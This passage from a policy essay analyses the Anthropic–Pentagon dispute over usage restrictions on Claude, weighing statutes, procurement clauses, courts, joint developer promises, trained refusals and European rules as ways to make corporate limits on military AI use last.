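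If refusing costs only the contract, Dogwood refuses, because it gives up $200 million to keep something worth $300 million. A supply chain risk designation adds a second loss, since defence contractors may have to stop using Dogwood's products too. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The expected cost of refusing is the lost contract plus the chance of a designation multiplied by the business it would destroy:

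| Chance of designation | Expected cost if it destroys $500 million of business | Expected cost if it destroys $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million |
| 5% | $225 million | $350 million |
| 20% | $300 million | $800 million |
| Certain | $700 million | $3.2 billion |

With $3 billion at stake, Dogwood should give in once it thinks the chance of a designation is above about 3 per cent. With $500 million at stake, it can hold out until the chance reaches 20 per cent. The government therefore has to punish only one company publicly for the rest to put the chance above zero. Some officials seem to have intended such a lesson. Duffy quotes a senior defence official who told Axios, more than a week before the deadline, that the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price".

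A rival that can replace Dogwood weakens its position even without a designation. Suppose $250 million of the restriction's $300 million value to Dogwood comes from preventing the dangerous use, and the other $50 million from its reputation. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will supply the same use, refusing prevents it only one time in five, so prevention is now worth $50 million. The restriction is then worth $100 million in total, and Dogwood should take the contract. A substitute also makes it easier for the government to punish a refusal, because soldiers lose less when the company that refused is gone. Michael told CNBC in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several suppliers is sensible purchasing, but it also leaves the next company that refuses on its own with less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

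The sums are rough, because the $200 million is a ceiling on revenue, not profit, and the estimates of lost business came from Anthropic, which had reason to make them high while asking judges for urgent help. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, though, the government did not dispute that the measures would deter an ordinary company from speaking out. The calculation also applies only to a company that cares solely about results. Some people will not do what they think is wrong even if somebody else certainly will, and a firm they run would not give its restriction less weight because a rival was ready to take the work.

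### Restrictions that survived

Anthropic had already heard the threat when it refused on 26 February to give up either restriction. It told the district court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic had not changed its position by the autumn, after losing in one court and winning in another.

Anthropic also remained commercially strong. Two weeks before the designation, it had raised $30 billion and its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so a two-year contract worth up to $200 million was less than one per cent of its business. Lin suspended most of the measures within a month, before contractors had fully cut their ties. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia all joined the small group using Mythos in April, although the first three also sell to the Pentagon. The accounting firm KPMG has made Claude available to more than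 276,000 staff. The designation did not ruin Anthropic, so other companies may conclude that Dogwood's worst case is unlikely.

However, Anthropic had advantages that most developers lack. It was rich enough to pay for lawsuits in two courts, and it had a model that the government soon wanted. A start-up that earned half its revenue from defence contractors might have had to settle in the first week.

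Less public forms of restraint have also survived. Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later, the Pentagon signed a classified agreement with the company. As with Project Maven, Google had left a project instead of setting conditions on how the Pentagon used its product.

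Anthropic kept its restrictions, but this also did less to prevent the two uses than it may seem, because the restrictions apply only to Claude. In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude from all their systems, and Pentagon staff now work with models from companies that accepted looser terms.

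## What could make restraint last

Anthropic's two restrictions cover only Claude, and the Pentagon has nearly finished replacing it. In September the department's chief technology officer said that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A limit can outlast a change of supplier only if it doesn't depend solely on one company's contract.

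### Statute

A statute would bind the Pentagon no matter which company's model it used. It would also limit contracts containing the clause Anthropic refused to sign, which permits "any lawful use", because a use that Congress banned would no longer be lawful. Officials could not object that a private firm had set the limit, since Congress would have set it.

Congress's best opportunity this year is the annual defence authorization bill, which sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June and included rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how the system selected targets and log failures and near misses. The Republican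 majority accepted this text although it largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, which aimed to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's AI rules | Require human supervision of autonomous weapons; bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | In the committee's defence bill, not yet law |
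| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Bar AI from nuclear targeting as well | Introduced on 2 June; the committee left this ban out |
| Representative Sam Liccardo's amendment | Forbid agencies to blacklist firms that refuse certain high-risk uses | Rejected by a House committee in March |
| Representative George Whitesides's amendment | Give some American suppliers notice of a supply chain finding and a chance to respond | Proposed for the House defence bill |

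By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers were already reconciling their texts, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

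The Senate text is more permissive about autonomous weapons than Anthropic's restriction was. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and much of what it wrote would turn the department's existing directive on autonomous weapons into law. A law would be harder to undo, because a defence secretary can replace a directive by signing a new one. But the directive's main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has never had a clear definition. Under the Senate text, the sailor who has three seconds to approve each shot would need the means to intervene, but his lawyers could still argue about whether three seconds was enough. The office that would test these weapons would also lose two-thirds of its funding under a budget request.

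The committee was less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators who had proposed bills. Anthropic most needs a statute on this subject, because it had complained that the law lets agencies buy records they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require court orders for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also found important gaps in Congress's efforts to protect civilians.

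Few members of Congress have tried to protect the act of refusing. Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed forbidding agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected his amendment 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Whitesides proposed a more modest amendment, which the House Armed Services Committee's list of amendments describes as covering domestic suppliers with a facility security clearance, which Anthropic had. A hearing lets a supplier correct officials' factual mistakes, but it would not have helped much against officials whose real objection was the refusal, because nobody disputed that Anthropic had refused.

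Once officials have called a limit dangerous, it is harder to remove from a statute than from a contract, because repeal requires a majority in both chambers of Congress. But Congress can accept officials' claims about a threat, as it did when it widened surveillance powers within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials can also secretly interpret a vague law broadly, which is a good reason to include definitions and record-keeping requirements in the text.

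### Procurement terms

For a few months, the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule seemed likely to spread to civilian agencies. On 6 March, three days after Hegseth signed the designation, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause for AI. The text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is dated February, so officials were probably writing it before the break with Anthropic.

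Under the draft, contractors would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the system could not have refused to answer on the basis of its maker's policies. The draft therefore covered trained refusals as well as contract terms. It also affected companies with no say over either. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, even though it had only clicked to accept the provider's standard terms.

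GSA removed both provisions in June after heavy criticism from industry. The revised draft limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract and to features the company already sold commercially. Contractors with ordinary worries about cost and liability won these changes through public comment, without anyone having to defend a position on autonomous weapons.

GSA issued the clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. The government can test a model for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but this matters only where those terms would take away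 a right that the clause gives the government. Still, a company that wants a usage restriction to survive would do better to negotiate it into the description of the work than to rely on a policy on its website.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the final version leaves less opportunity for "political weaponization" than the drafts did. But he says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that an official still has "a little bit of room" to try to coerce a vendor. One obvious way is to use the right to suspend use at any time, which is milder than a designation because the company loses only that agency's business.

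The Pentagon's own rule remains in place. A negotiated alternative would have to address the reasonable part of the department's fear, that a model might stop working when soldiers need it. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on without the government's prior approval. A developer could promise this in its contract and ask to keep a usage restriction in return. The two sides could also settle borderline cases, such as missile defence, beforehand so that no officer would have to phone the company for an exception.

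Such a contract would greatly weaken officials' case that the restriction endangers anyone. It would not satisfy an official who thinks no supplier should limit a lawful use, which has been the Pentagon's formal position since January. But the Pentagon accepted a surveillance clause from OpenAI in March, so it is evidently more flexible with a supplier it wants to keep.

### Courts

A court can lift a penalty, but it will not make the Pentagon buy Claude or accept a contract clause it dislikes. Lin's judgment protected Anthropic's other business and its right to compete for federal work, but the Pentagon kept replacing Claude. Even if Anthropic won completely at the rehearing, the department could still choose suppliers that impose no restrictions.

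The protection also depends on whether a company refuses publicly. Anthropic won its retaliation claim in California because it had argued in public. A firm that quietly turned down the same term would have less speech on which to base a claim, so companies have an odd incentive to quarrel with the government openly. In the D.C. Circuit, the claim failed despite Anthropic's public argument. CCIA worries that this ruling undermines suppliers' freedom to set commercial terms at all.

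How quickly courts rule also matters, because a small company might not survive months of exclusion while it waits. In California, Anthropic won temporary relief within three weeks of suing. It waited more than six months for the other ruling, with the exclusion in force throughout, and then lost.

Court victories may help later companies more than the company that won them. If judges reliably struck down the wider penalties, a developer like the fictional Dogwood would risk less business by refusing, so it could keep refusing even if designation were much more likely.

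### A joint promise by developers

If every capable developer refused the same use, the Pentagon could not get around the refusal by switching suppliers. But competitors who agree on what they will not sell risk breaking antitrust law, and a safety motive is not a dependable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe structures. In 1990 the Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees.

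The lawyers' case is uncomfortably close to the AI developers' situation, since the lawyers' customer was also a government. Developers would reply that the lawyers wanted more money, whereas developers would be giving up revenue. They could cite a 1982 decision in which the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its aims were political. The argument is respectable, but few general counsels would risk a company on it, particularly when the Justice Department answers to the same president as the Pentagon. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and shield them from antitrust claims, but an administration is unlikely to sponsor limits on itself. Governments brought companies together to make the joint safety commitments of 2023 and 2024, and neither set restricts military use.

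Developers face less antitrust risk when they lobby Congress jointly, which the law generally allows even when competitors want legislation that benefits them. Each can also announce its own limits without making an agreement with anyone.

Even a legal agreement would be fragile. Suppose eight developers promise to refuse a particular use, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise for a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, and the Pentagon needs only one to give in. Each developer also has more reason to give in when the others refuse, because it would get all the work. The Pentagon could also adapt a capable model whose weights are public.

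Calling the restraint a threat could weaken or strengthen an industry-wide agreement to maintain it. Officials could more easily alarm people about an entire industry refusing the armed forces than about one company doing so. But they could not exclude the entire industry, because then they would have no models.

### Restrictions inside the model

A company can sign away a contract term, but it has to retrain a model to remove its trained refusals. A trained restriction also keeps working on classified networks, where the developer can't see what its customer is doing. For both reasons, it protects better than a contract, and the D.C. Circuit majority could treat it as a form of control over the product.

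Officials have not been consistent about whether such restrictions are a defect. In March GSA wanted to prohibit refusals based on a supplier's policies. Its final clause requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails, so GSA now treats losing a guardrail as a problem. The June memorandum makes it hard to add a refusal to a model in military use, but it could also help a developer, because a refusal present when the Pentagon tested and accepted the model is part of what the Pentagon agreed to take.

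A developer should therefore disclose what its model refuses and let government testers confirm it before installation. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to document the government-related questions that their models decline. Disclosure answers a charge of sabotage well but a charge of obstruction poorly, and the majority used Anthropic's published descriptions of its training against the company.

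Training also works better for some restrictions than for others. A model can learn to recognise a request for help with a nerve agent, but it has much more trouble telling whether location records came from a warrant or a data broker, or whether a person will review the target it has picked. Anthropic's two disputed restrictions depend on facts like these, which a customer can leave out of the prompt. A government with enough money can also ask a supplier to train a more permissive version. Anthropic trained one, to a degree, with Claude Gov.

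### European rules

Constantin argues that this dispute could not have happened in the same way in Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts any system that only armed forces or security agencies use, so a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on. The Act therefore neither prevents a government from punishing a refusal nor authorises it to do so.

Constantin adds that there would be no designation to challenge. That is true of the AI Act but too reassuring about European law in general. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a government exclude a bidder it considers not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and the government can rely on secret evidence. A minister could try to use that power against a developer that insisted on restrictions. The developer could ask a national review body or court to examine the decision.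 The exclusion would apply to bidding for defence contracts, so it would give no basis for a ban like Hegseth's on private business. For the most sensitive purchases, governments can set the directive aside to protect essential security interests.

European rules do more to limit police surveillance, because the exemption covers only uses that are exclusively military or security-related. For example, the AI Act tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, whatever the supplier's contract permits. These rules don't help an American company in a dispute with its own government, and European governments also make demands of companies, as Britain did with its orders to Apple.

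### Staff, customers and investors

In 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to leave Project Maven, when leaving carried no penalty. Staff have had less success since. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, but both companies had already signed with the Pentagon. Employees seem to strengthen a company that already wants to refuse, because its leaders know some of the best people would resign if it gave in. They have not been able to stop a company that wants the contract, at least in 2026.

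Customers mostly want a reliable product, and whether they support a developer in a dispute with the government depends on their own business. A bank has little reason to care whether the Pentagon likes its AI supplier, but a defence contractor may have to choose between the Pentagon and the supplier. Anthropic could refuse the government largely because most of its revenue came from customers more like the bank. A developer that wants to keep its restrictions would be wise to make sure, before any dispute begins, that it doesn't rely on the government for much of its income.

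Investors have reason to prefer a settlement. A group the court called "Values-Led Investors" backed Anthropic in the appeal, but Amazon and Google matter more because both own part of Anthropic and sell to the Pentagon, and neither abandoned the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit. This protects them from shareholders who think they should have signed, but not from a government.

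### Should private restraint give way to legislatures?

Some people regard a developer's restrictions as a necessary stopgap while the law is missing or out of date. Amodei took roughly this position on surveillance. The best argument for it is that a company's excessive caution is much easier to undo than mass surveillance. Congress can overrule an overly cautious company, or the Pentagon can buy from somebody else, but once agencies have assembled and copied a record of everyone's movements, a later law will not reliably get rid of it. A refusal can also make legislators take up a question they had neglected. Liccardo wrote his amendment in response to the Anthropic dispute, and several senators introduced bills on military AI around June, although the dispute was probably not their only reason.

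Nobody has said when the stopgap ends, which weakens this position. If Congress debated purchased data and decided to allow its use, Anthropic could still say that the law had fallen behind. A stopgap that one company maintains may also have little effect when its rivals accept looser terms.

Others think private limits should yield to rules made by legislatures. Thayer, who supported the government in court, wants publicly accountable officials to set the terms of war. People who distrust this administration can also want Congress to decide. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, called for strong limits in the defence bill. A statute covers every supplier, and voters can remove the people who wrote it. A company's restrictions depend on who runs it, and the next chief executive might drop them or forbid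 something most of the public wants.

But this argument applies only if a legislature has made a rule to yield to. The "any lawful use" requirement comes from a memorandum by Hegseth, not from Congress. A developer that gives way before Congress acts is deferring to the department that wants to use its product. Congress's silence might mean that members are content with the present law, but it could just as well mean that they have not dealt with the question.

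The two sides could probably accept an agreement that a developer's restriction will lapse once Congress has legislated on the same subject. If the Senate text became law, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would expire, though the company could still decline to supply a model it thought too unreliable. The surveillance restriction would stay, because the committee wrote so little about surveillance. Lawyers would argue over whether a vague statute was enough to end a restriction, but they would at least be arguing about what Congress had decided.
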